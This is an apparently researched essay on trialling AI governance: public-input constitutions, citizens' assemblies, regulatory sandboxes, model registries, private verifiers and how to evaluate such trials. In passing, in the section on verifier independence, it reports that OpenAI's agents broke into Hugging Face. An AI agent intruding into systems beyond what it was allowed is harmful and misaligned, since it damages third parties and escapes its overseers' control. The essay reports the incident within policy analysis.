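In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", which was then a list of principles for choosing the better of two responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organizations replaced the company's list with one from the public.

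A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who, as a group, matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers turned away people who knew nothing about generative AI, because an earlier pilot that admitted them had produced poor data. They supplied 21 example statements because people in pilots without examples were often confused about what to write. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one.

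The participants wrote 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that this kind of training could not implement, such as having the model report crimes, which left 275. They ranked these by group-aware consensus. The votes did not determine a cutoff, so the organisers went down the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

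About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it was less biased than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. But they showed that a company could train a model on rules from a thousand members of the public without making it worse, which was not obvious beforehand.

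*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this objection, because a statement had to do well in both opinion groups that Polis found. But the score would not have protected a religious minority of 2% scattered across the two groups.

The experiment had little effect on the company's later decisions. Anthropic did add one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution. Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts but none from the general public. She thinks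 Anthropic has its proof of concept and lacks only the will to use it.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with different methods of setting AI rules democratically, and nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what the teams had learned. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so a sample that looks balanced by age and income can still be skewed in its views on AI. One team working in the Philippines had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition handled the local languages badly. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a company that asks people once and then trains on their answers for two years may be following views they no longer hold.

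Another team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. A few people in each of the team's sessions thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the majority wanted. No voting method will satisfy them, and it is better for organisers to publish the disagreement than to report only an average.

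OpenAI promised to form a team that would build public input into its models. In August 2025 the company compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules, but it chose which disagreements to act on. Landemore, who advised the grants programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

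### Recent consultations and proposed assemblies

vTaiwan turned to AI itself in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted on Polis about how to regulate AI, and 44 volunteers attended a workshop in Taipei a few days later. Polis found five opinion groups, the most it can report, which works out at about 21 people each. Volunteers in such small numbers can't speak for Taiwan. They could still test the workshop's procedure, which measured opinions before and after the discussion to see whether talking had changed anyone's mind.

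In May 2026, California's governor opened Engaged California, an online consultation programme that began after the Los Angeles fires, to every resident and asked for their views on AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most wanted to hold companies responsible for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for using AI safely. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy.

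Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, criticises polls for giving only broad indications of what the public wants, and an open consultation can easily have the same weakness. To learn more, organisers need to ask about difficult trade-offs, not just aims that few politicians would oppose in principle. For example, they might ask whether the accident investigation board should publish a company's logs when these would explain an accident but also reveal a security flaw. A group that has spent a weekend discussing that question could tell the board's designers something they didn't know.

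A citizens' assembly gives people time to consider such questions. Organisers choose its members by lot and then brief them. So far, more assemblies on AI have been proposed than held. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly then being prepared, but its first topic was to be climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build assemblies into international AI governance, launched a white paper in July 2026 and by September was helping people design local assemblies. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens, who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates.

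Landemore wants to start faster, with AI companies using their chatbots to consult people around the world within months. Anthropic has shown that it can reach enough people. Its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. Slower online deliberation among people would then correct the first draft produced by the chatbot consultation, and national and global assemblies could replace it. She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy and that AI models may distort the views they summarise. Another problem is that the companies would be collecting and sorting public opinion about how far to restrict them. A trial could check for distortion by giving the same 5,000 answers to three rival models and a team of human readers, then comparing the summaries.

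*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) would give the assembly the harder job of helping to set the pace of AI development. The essay argues that AI companies and governments might slow down together if each could trust the others to do so, but that evaluators engaged by the companies can't provide this trust. It calls for an assembly independent of both companies and governments. Its members could reasonably judge how much risk is acceptable, but they could not tell whether a company was secretly training a larger model, so they would depend on inspectors whom the rivals also trusted.

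*What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* makes this distinction more generally. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly, but not to working out why a system failed, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand, while there is time to deliberate. Some prior public judgment about when the government may cut off millions of users would have been useful in June 2026.

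### A party that takes suggestions

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, lets the public propose policies to it directly. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded it in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. In February 2026, the party won 11 seats in the more powerful lower house, with 3.97 million votes (6.9%), according to Asia Times (2026).

Anno had tried the idea while running for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers suggest changes to one another's code, and invited the public to edit it. His team later built a friendlier chat program for suggestions, and then an AI interviewer that questions voters about an issue. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that most of the interviews are short and not all are sincere, but some people are willing to explain their views at length.

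As the team received more proposals, it adopted a much smaller share of them. In 2024 it received 104 and adopted 85, or 82%. For the 2025 manifesto it received 8,559, of which *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025) counts 192 that were adopted directly and 95 more that the policy team drew on, together about 3%. Many of the 8,559 were presumably duplicates or bad ideas, so a low adoption rate isn't a failure in itself. But when a party rejects nearly every proposal, the people who sort them have most of the power, and voters need to know how they do it.

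The party's influence on law is still limited. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party decided against rapid growth in July and set out to build a record, partly by submitting bills jointly with other parties. If a voter's suggestion became law that way, it would be much better evidence for the method than a manifesto.

### Hall's objection

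Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who has also worked with Meta on outside oversight of its content moderation, started a laboratory called Free Systems in late 2025 because he thought academic research was too slow for AI. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) describes how the laboratory publishes new research every week, including experiments, software prototypes and tests of AI models. In one study, the laboratory asked AI models how to vote in Japan. Every model recommended the Communist Party to users with left-of-centre views. The party's newspaper has an open archive, while the major news outlets block AI models. Organisers who plan to let an assembly's members use a chatbot to inform themselves should run a similar check first.

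Weekly publication leaves less time to catch mistakes. When Hall had Claude update one of his older papers, Claude did well overall but got some things wrong. But publishing weekly also lets critics respond while the work is still going on. Under one Free Systems post, readers asked who would own and pay for AI agents that represent voters, and were told in reply that this was a key question that needed more thought.

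Hall's best-known criticism applies to most of the trials in AI companies. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, interprets it, enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Hall thinks a document the company can change at will is "not an effective safeguard", and that people need something closer to a separation of powers. If so, it matters little whether a thousand Americans or ten employees wrote the document.

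This is correct as a claim about safeguards. A safeguard has to hold even when the company would prefer that it didn't, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use the public's constitution. Some decisions should not be the company's to make. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* gives the example of using AI to choose bombing targets, which it says is a matter for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

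An advisory trial can still test a procedure. The 2023 experiment showed that people needed examples before they could write useful principles, that the votes did not determine a cut-off, and that someone had to translate ordinary sentences into training instructions. Anyone designing a binding version will face the same problems, whether a company charter or an act of Congress makes it binding. But companies and lobbyists would probably care much more about who wrote the 21 example statements if the result were binding.

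A company could partly meet Hall's objection without a new law. Before the participants met, it could promise to adopt every principle that reached a stated level of support, or to explain publicly within sixty days why it refused. An outside panel would announce whether the company had kept its word. The company could still break the promise, but the trial would at least show what it did with a result it disliked. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, two writers warn that online platforms can produce engagement without influence unless an institution commits to act. If a company refuses to make such a promise, the organisers should tell the participants before they give up their weekend.

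### What openness gains and costs

Publishing a trial lets other people find its faults. Gelauff could study so many Polis conversations because their organisers had released the votes, and because the code is public, he could trace a bug that affected the choice of statements from March 2025 to July 2026. Huang and colleagues also released their data and calculations. The two opinion groups in their paper add up to 1,094 people, although the sample was 1,002. The paper also labels the same set of scores "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought safer. These are small slips, but readers could not have found them if the organisers had published only a summary.

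Openness also makes trials easier to copy. People in Finland, Slovakia, Brazil and elsewhere have adapted Polis or rebuilt it, and Gelauff found usable data from 271 conversations. But publishing results is not enough if nobody reads them. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* describes a meeting in August 2026 where participants complained that democracy projects often knew little about one another and that competition for funding could turn collaborators into rivals.

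The third benefit is legitimacy, which is hard to measure. People may accept a decision they dislike if they could see how the organisers reached it, though what they see may also make them trust it less.

However, an open procedure is easier to game. Gelauff left out two conversations because he doubted the integrity of the votes. His account of the published formula also suggests that it is easy to attack. Other things being equal, a statement whose first five responses are all passes gets only about 1/1,300 of the weight it would get if all five were agreements. Five early participants could therefore keep a statement they disliked from reaching almost anyone else. Keeping the formula secret would be a poor defence, because it would also hide any bias in it. Organisers could show every new statement to fifty randomly chosen people before the formula took effect, and verify that each participant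 is a different person.

Open trials attract interference from politicians as well as hackers. Lawfare argues that governments will probably try to amend AI constitutions because they affect how models behave. Governments would have a similar reason to interfere in a public trial that visibly shaped a model. The choice of sponsor can also affect whether people accept the results. Engaged California is a programme of a Democratic governor, whose office announced the results as an addition to his own AI policies, so Republicans may discount them whatever the participants said. Sponsors from both parties, with equal control over the questions, would make the results harder to dismiss, though they might also agree to leave out anything controversial.

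Security concerns limit what organisers can publish, especially about AI. A report on an accident may teach criminals how to repeat it, and if a testing body releases its questions, models will soon be trained on the answers. These risks don't justify keeping the whole trial secret. The organisers can publish how they chose the participants, what rules they followed, how people voted and why they reached each decision. They can withhold technical logs and live test questions, and let a few independent reviewers with access to everything confirm or dispute the published account. Before the trial begins, they should list what they will withhold, because afterwards it will be tempting to treat an embarrassing failure as a security matter.

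## Running trials that have legal force

A trial with legal force changes what people may or must do. Taiwan's consultation on Uber and Anthropic's public constitution had no such force, since the ministries chose to listen to the public and Anthropic could drop the constitution whenever it liked. A government can run a trial with legal force by relaxing its rules for a few firms, or by creating a new duty or a new kind of supervisor and watching how it works. Governments have far more practice at relaxing rules than at creating duties or supervisors on trial.

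### How a regulatory sandbox works

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox for firms with new financial products, and more than fifty countries now have similar sandboxes.

When a firm applies for a place, the FCA asks whether the product is really new, whether customers would benefit, whether the firm needs a sandbox and whether it is ready to start. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 tested a product.

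The firm and the FCA then agree on which rules to alter. The firm might get a licence that covers only the test, a waiver of one rule, or a letter in which the FCA promises not to punish the firm if it keeps to the plan. A regulator can usually waive only rules it wrote itself, so acts of Parliament still apply.

A case officer supervises the test, which lasted up to six months in the early rounds. The plan limits the number of customers and may require the firm to warn them that they are in a test or to set aside money for compensation.

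The firm usually remains liable if the product harms someone, because a promise not to punish binds only the regulator, so customers can still sue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but still has to pay for damage to other people.

Before the test starts, the firm also has to plan its exit, so that it can stop at any point without leaving customers stranded. Afterwards it gets a full licence, redesigns the product or gives up.

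The last step is a report. Without one, a sandbox benefits only the firms inside it, because nobody else learns from the trial. Firms in the FCA's sandbox write a final report for the regulator. In the EU, the national authority writes an exit report but can publish it only if the company agrees, so outsiders will probably hear more about successes than failures.

Programmers also use the word "sandbox" for a sealed computing environment, which doesn't change any legal rules. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe one they built in Finland, where companies and universities can try out AI tools while the system logs every approval. Those logs might be useful to a regulator, but using the platform gives a company no legal protection.

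### What the British evidence shows

In the best-known study of the FCA's sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than firms that had not entered, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The economists think that the FCA's scrutiny reassured investors who could not easily judge a new firm, and that the sandbox made it cheaper to deal with regulation.

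The FCA may have picked firms that would have done well anyway. Firms entered in successive rounds, which helped the economists separate the effect of entry from other trends, but the best-prepared firms may have applied first.

Even if the sandbox caused the whole 15% increase in capital raised, that would be weak evidence of safety. Investors might invest more in a product because the test had removed its faults, or because the FCA's approval was good advertising. Comparing customers' losses inside and outside the sandbox would be necessary to learn whether the altered rules protected people as well as the ordinary ones.

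### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but many governments were behind, and in the spring of 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give them more time. Spain, which had started early, chose twelve AI systems for its sandbox in 2025 and used the experience to write public guides for other companies. The European sandboxes relax the rules fairly little, since officials mainly help a company work out how to comply with the act before it sells a product.

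Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to sign agreements that relax particular state rules for one company for a year, with a possible extension. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system renews prescriptions in that class on its own.

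This is a sensible way to start, but it can reliably catch only common mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 50 renewals, the doctors would almost certainly see one among the first 250. If it made one in every 1,000, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none.

Texas's AI law has provided for a sandbox since January 2026. A company can stay in it for up to 36 months, during which the state will not punish it for breaking rules the state has waived. Every quarter, it must report on how its AI system is performing and how the company is dealing with risks. The law's central prohibitions, such as the one on building AI to encourage self-harm, still apply.

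Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive federal rules for two years at a time, up to a total of ten years. If an agency didn't object by the deadline, the office could assume that it agreed. ChatGPT has existed for less than ten years, so a ten-year waiver would be closer to a change in the law than to a trial.

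### Trials of products and trials of regulators

The Utah agreement tests whether software can renew prescriptions safely, but not whether Utah's AI office can tell safe software from unsafe. Approving ten safe products would not show that the office would refuse an unsafe one.

Regulators learn from product trials. Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots, and the legislature passed a law on them in 2025. But a trial shows whether a regulatory system works only if the organisers vary the system itself or give it cases whose answers they already know.

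Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial with legal force in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Working with the state regulator, they divided 473 factories into two groups at random. One group kept the old system. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), reports that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely state that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also polluted less.

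There are too few leading AI developers for an experiment of that size. AI audits are also harder to check. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Still, testing the auditors as well as the companies would work for AI.

### Registering models and agents

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes new institutions that governments could test this way. She argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that most debate about AI law is about which rules to have, and that the bodies and procedures that produce rules get too little attention.

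She starts with a registry of the most advanced models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, about a model's size, training data, testing and capabilities. The model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that registration begin just above the size of the largest model then available. They chose that threshold because governments' knowledge did not extend past it, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

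Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. This would spread the work of enforcement across thousands of businesses and give the government an "off-switch", because buyers would have to stop using any model whose registration it suspended. In June 2026, American officials had to use an export control that applied only to foreigners. A registry would have been a better tool for withdrawing a model, but officials could misuse it just as easily unless the law specified who could suspend a registration and on what evidence.

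Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents that make contracts or run businesses. Someone who suffers a loss needs to know whom to sue, and an agent working unsupervised for days may leave no obvious trace of its owner. In the simplest version, each agent would have a public identity linked to a responsible person or company. If legislatures later let agents own property, sue and be sued in their own name, as corporations can, the registry would also have to record their assets.

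A government could test the off-switch cheaply by registering a harmless model, persuading forty businesses to use it for routine work, suspending it without warning, and timing how long each business took to stop using it. The businesses could also record what else broke as a result.

Hadfield observes that the United States has no AI registration system, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), New York has since begun to register large AI developers through a portal, opened on 10 November, where they also file the reports that the state's RAISE Act requires. The off-switch depends on buyers checking individual models, but the portal registers only companies.

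### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would choose the outcome it wanted and license several independent verifiers to make sure AI developers achieved it. Each developer would have to hire one of these verifiers and meet its requirements.

Suppose the government required chatbots to keep dangerously wrong medical advice below one case in 100,000 conversations. One verifier might make developers run a large set of tests before every release. Another might monitor live conversations, and a third might build an AI system to check the chatbot's answers. Developers could choose whichever method was cheapest or least disruptive. The government would then check the error rates of each verifier's clients. If the rates were too high, the verifier could lose its licence, and its clients would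 have to find another verifier.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body in American finance, is a partial precedent. It writes rules for firms that trade securities and can fine or expel them, while a government agency approves its rules and oversees it. But FINRA has no competitors, and the agency does not judge it by outcomes. Hadfield wants competition because nobody yet knows how to make AI safe in most of these respects. Finding out will take heavy investment, and she thinks private firms could attract more money and talent than a government office could.

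She also thinks it is more democratic. Governments now often leave companies or industry standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, elected officials would set that level, and the verifiers would only work out how to achieve it.

The proposal depends on governments being able to measure outcomes without understanding the methods. This is plausible for medical advice, since officials could have doctors check a random sample of conversations. It is much less plausible for one of Hadfield's own examples, that a model should not make a biological weapon easier to develop than other tools already do. Years may pass without an attack even if the verifiers are useless, so officials would have to rely on laboratory tests of the models, which require much of the expertise that Hadfield hopes to find in the private sector. A first trial would therefore be more informative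 if it dealt with a frequent, measurable harm, but success there would be weak evidence that the same system could prevent a rare catastrophe.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer could choose to meet the standards of a private body authorised by the government. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. The government would authorise several bodies so that different approaches could compete. Oversight would apply to whole companies instead of individual models, because models change too often.

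### Four states, four approaches

American states have begun to try out parts of these ideas, in the tradition of Brandeis's "laboratories".

California's legislature changed SB 813 substantially before the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes. In an early version, the state attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to write criteria for recognising verifiers. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

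Lawmakers also dropped a clause that allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the new standards worked. The clause was still in the bill in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The analysis includes a 2024 passage in which Anthropic said that the way to learn what kind of testing regime is appropriate is to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". The final law instead sets up working groups of safety experts and engineers from rival companies. These groups may write better criteria than the agency would alone, but they won't find out how a verifier behaves with a paying client.

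An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. No other state had required this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit is narrower than Hadfield's proposal, because a company could follow every required procedure and still release a dangerous model.

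Of these programmes, only Connecticut's is designed as a trial of verification itself. According to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. Each applicant must say which harms it wants to prevent, how much risk is acceptable, how it will measure success and what it will do when a model falls short. This resembles the bargain that Dorf and Sabel recommended, in which local experimenters declare their goals and measures in advance.

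The programme may be evaluated too early, though. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) gives 31 December 2028 as the deadline for the evaluation, only fifteen months after the law takes effect. If the department needs six months to choose the verifiers, they will have worked for nine months at most. That is long enough to discover that an application form is confusing or that developers refuse to share data, but probably too short to discover that verifiers have become too friendly with their clients.

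Connecticut also reverses an important part of Hadfield's design. She wants elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas in Connecticut each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the department decides whether to approve the verifier. This may be reasonable in an experiment, since it could produce five definitions to compare, but in a permanent system it would let private firms make a public decision.

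Virginia's law only orders a study. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verifiers. Fathom also sponsored California's bill, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal, so a good deal of the enthusiasm in different states comes from one organisation. In Congress, one legislator from each party has drafted a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license verifiers and large developers would hire them (DLA Piper, 2026).

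| State | Approach | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| California | The state recognises verifiers, but developers need not use them | Whether developers hire verifiers voluntarily |
| Illinois | Large developers must have an annual audit | Whether auditors find breaches that developers missed or hid |
| Connecticut | Up to five verifiers take part in a temporary pilot | Which definitions and measures of risk are workable |
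| Virginia | A legislative commission studies the idea | Little about how verifiers behave in practice |

These differences make the states more useful for comparison than the nearly identical laws that OpenAI praised. Researchers will have to compare the verifiers' work directly, for example by checking how many known faults each one finds. Counting accidents in each state won't work, because people in all four use the same models. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix a fault, Californians benefit too.

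### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*. California tries to prevent it by barring verifiers from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but lets them take payment at market rates from the companies they assess. A verifier therefore still knows that it could lose next year's business if it writes a harsh report.

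The cost of the work makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and that OpenAI paid for them. Few non-profits could easily replace that much support if a company withdrew it, though the payment doesn't show that METR was lenient.

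Hadfield replies that a verifier would lose all its business if the government took away its licence. Rival verifiers would also have a reason to expose cheating. She claims only that the risk of capture is probably no higher than with public regulators, who face political pressure and often lack money and expertise.

The threat works better when detection is more likely. Suppose a verifier could earn an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 10% a year. The government could probably make the risk that high for medical advice by checking conversations, but a verifier that was lenient about biological weapons might go undetected for a decade.

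Verifiers may also have too few clients. If five companies build nearly all the most capable models and three verifiers share them, each verifier will have only one or two important clients and will depend heavily on them. The government may hesitate to close a verifier whose clients have nowhere else to go. Hadfield accepts that the market needs enough business to support competition and that developers must be able to switch verifiers easily, but a law can't create more frontier developers.

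One remedy Anthropic suggests is for the government to rate verifiers on the rigor of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying verifiers from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies. Random assignment and common funding were also central to the Gujarat reform, so there is unusually good evidence that they can make auditors more honest. They would reduce the competition that Hadfield wants, because verifiers would no longer have to win clients, but verifiers could still compete for good ratings.

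Connecticut could test these remedies in its pilot. Researchers could prepare six models and secretly weaken the safeguards of three. All five verifiers would examine all six, sometimes chosen by a developer and sometimes assigned at random and paid with public money. If the same verifier was tougher when the developer had not chosen it, the state would have evidence that developer choice makes verification more lenient, which no working group could provide.

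Honest verifiers can still be wrong. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy argue that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in new expertise, but that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build. If all five verifiers missed the weakened safeguards, the main problem would be the science of testing, and changing who pays the verifiers would not solve it.

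### New York's public testing centre

New York is putting public money into AI testing. On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. More than 80 researchers from across the state will take part, and they plan to test advanced AI systems independently and do basic research. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine whether systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise people's privacy.

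The centre does not have to please AI companies to win their business. Its initial money came from a $30 million gift, from donors led by the Binghamton graduate Tom Secunda, and $25 million from the state, according to an earlier SUNY announcement (2026). It can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing programme that the state runs with private partners and whose board Secunda chairs. The centre does depend on a governor and a donor who will want it to look successful, but this dependence is milder than relying on AI companies would be.

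The researchers can run openly available models on Empire AI's machines, but the leading American companies keep their best models on their own systems. To test those, the centre must buy access or accept it as a gift, as METR did. At $400,000 per investigation, the whole $55 million would pay for fewer than 140 investigations, with nothing left for salaries.

Getting access to models before release is harder. Anthropic proposes that an outside evaluator should see a developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and get reasonable answers to its questions. If the centre can test only models that have already been released, it may still find serious faults, but by then millions of people could be using them. A voluntary agreement with one or two companies would be a good early test of how much they are willing to show.

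The centre could strengthen enforcement of an existing New York law, the RAISE Act, which lets the state attorney general sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. Government Technology reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for such companies. But independent test results could help the attorney general show that a published safety claim was false, and that might hurt a developer more than the fine.

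A public centre could work alongside private verifiers. Anthropic expects that government evaluators could eventually supplement them or even take over their work. In the meantime, New York's researchers could repeat a random sample of private verifiers' tests, as the second team of inspectors did in Gujarat. This would need far fewer staff than testing every model, and it would help regulators decide which verifiers to trust. It would work only if the state could attract people good enough to spot a verifier's mistakes, and the centre's early results could show whether it can.

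### Sandboxes as deregulation

Critics of sandboxes worry that a government can remove protections by calling the removal an experiment. If a company gets a waiver, keeps it for years and publishes little, the public bears the risk while the company gets most of the benefit. Companies may also push states to compete by taking their products to whichever offers the most generous waiver.

Supporters reply that the old rule may also do harm. If a doctor must sign every renewal, patients can be left without medicine they have taken safely for years. A firm in a sandbox may also face closer supervision than its competitors outside. These are good arguments for Utah's prescription trial, where doctors check the early results and the state has excluded some riskier drugs. They are weaker for a ten-year federal waiver that might be granted by default because an agency missed a deadline.

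A useful safeguard is to make the regulator state beforehand which results would bring the old rule back. If no result would, the government has already decided to deregulate and should defend that decision openly. Sandboxes can also make rules stricter. A state could offer companies a faster decision on another permit if they let outsiders test their models before release, then measure how much delay the tests caused and how many faults they found.

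### Who volunteers

Nearly every sandbox admits only firms that apply, and California's verifiers will see only developers that choose to hire them. Careful companies may volunteer because they expect to do well. Suppose six of ten developers are careful, and five of them volunteer, along with one of the four careless ones. An official who judged the industry by the volunteers would conclude that five-sixths of developers were careful, when only three-fifths are.

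Ball's offer of legal protection would attract more firms, but perhaps a different mix, because protection from lawsuits over misuse is most valuable to companies whose models people often misuse. Attracting risky companies would help if the private bodies enforced a high standard, because those companies would come under supervision. But if the bodies were lenient, the offer would protect companies that lawsuits might otherwise have forced to improve. Anthropic says that complying with a federal safety regime should not give developers immunity under state law.

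Illinois avoids the problem by requiring every large developer to have an audit, but this leaves no similar unaudited developers to compare them with. A legislature could get some of that comparison by requiring audits for everyone but drawing lots to decide who goes first. There would be perhaps six or eight companies, too few for reliable statistics. But the second group would go a year without an auditor, and its auditors could then look for serious problems from that year that the companies had failed to report.

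## Judging whether a prototype worked

Drawing lots for the first audits would give a legislature something to compare, but a comparison is only one part of judging a trial. A sound evaluation starts before the trial and has five steps:

1. State publicly which results would count as failure.
2. Choose a comparison, such as the old procedure, a similar place or a rival design.
3. Measure several things, including some that the founders would rather leave out.
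4. Stress the design with hard cases, heavy workloads and people who try to defeat it.
5. Publish the results along with the records behind them.

### Trapped administrators

Governments often skip these steps because politicians have promised that a reform will work and can't risk finding out that it didn't, as the American psychologist Donald Campbell explained in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969).

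Campbell called officials in this position "trapped administrators" and gave them ironic advice. They should launch the reform in the worst year, when things are almost certain to improve. They should collect testimonials, because people who have put time into a programme tend to be polite about it, especially if they must give their names and will deal with the same officials again. They should also compare people who finished the programme with people who dropped out, since those who finished would probably have done better even without it.

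The sponsors of the accident investigation board could do much the same without meaning to. They might have an investigator ask engineers at the three volunteer companies whether the interviews were useful, and most engineers would say yes because the investigator may be back next month.

Campbell proposed that politicians commit to solving a problem instead of to a particular solution. They would announce that they were trying Policy A and would switch to Policy B if there was no significant improvement after five years. For example, a government might say that too many AI accidents go unexplained, and that it will try a board without compulsory powers for a year. If the board gets the logs it needs in fewer than four-fifths of its cases, the government will try a board that can demand them. An official could then report that the voluntary board had failed and still be doing the job well.

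Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge policies rather than individual administrators, because officials who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements. This may be unrealistic, since voters have good reason to want to know which officials are incompetent, and an opposition party will probably attack a failed trial however carefully the government introduced it. Campbell himself feared that politics might permanently prevent a truly experimental approach.

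The organisers of a trial should define failure in numbers. For the accident board, they might write that the design fails if the board misses the cause in more than six of sixty planted cases, if a quarter of its investigations take longer than ninety days, or if engineers at two of the three companies refuse to be interviewed. They should also say which results would be too unclear to act on, because small trials often produce unclear results, which are easy to present as mild successes.

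### Five things to measure

| Measure | Meaning | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | How often the institution gets the right answer | Planted cases with known answers; separate teams working on the same real case |
| Speed | Time from the first report to a decision that others can use | Dates in the case log, including unfinished cases |
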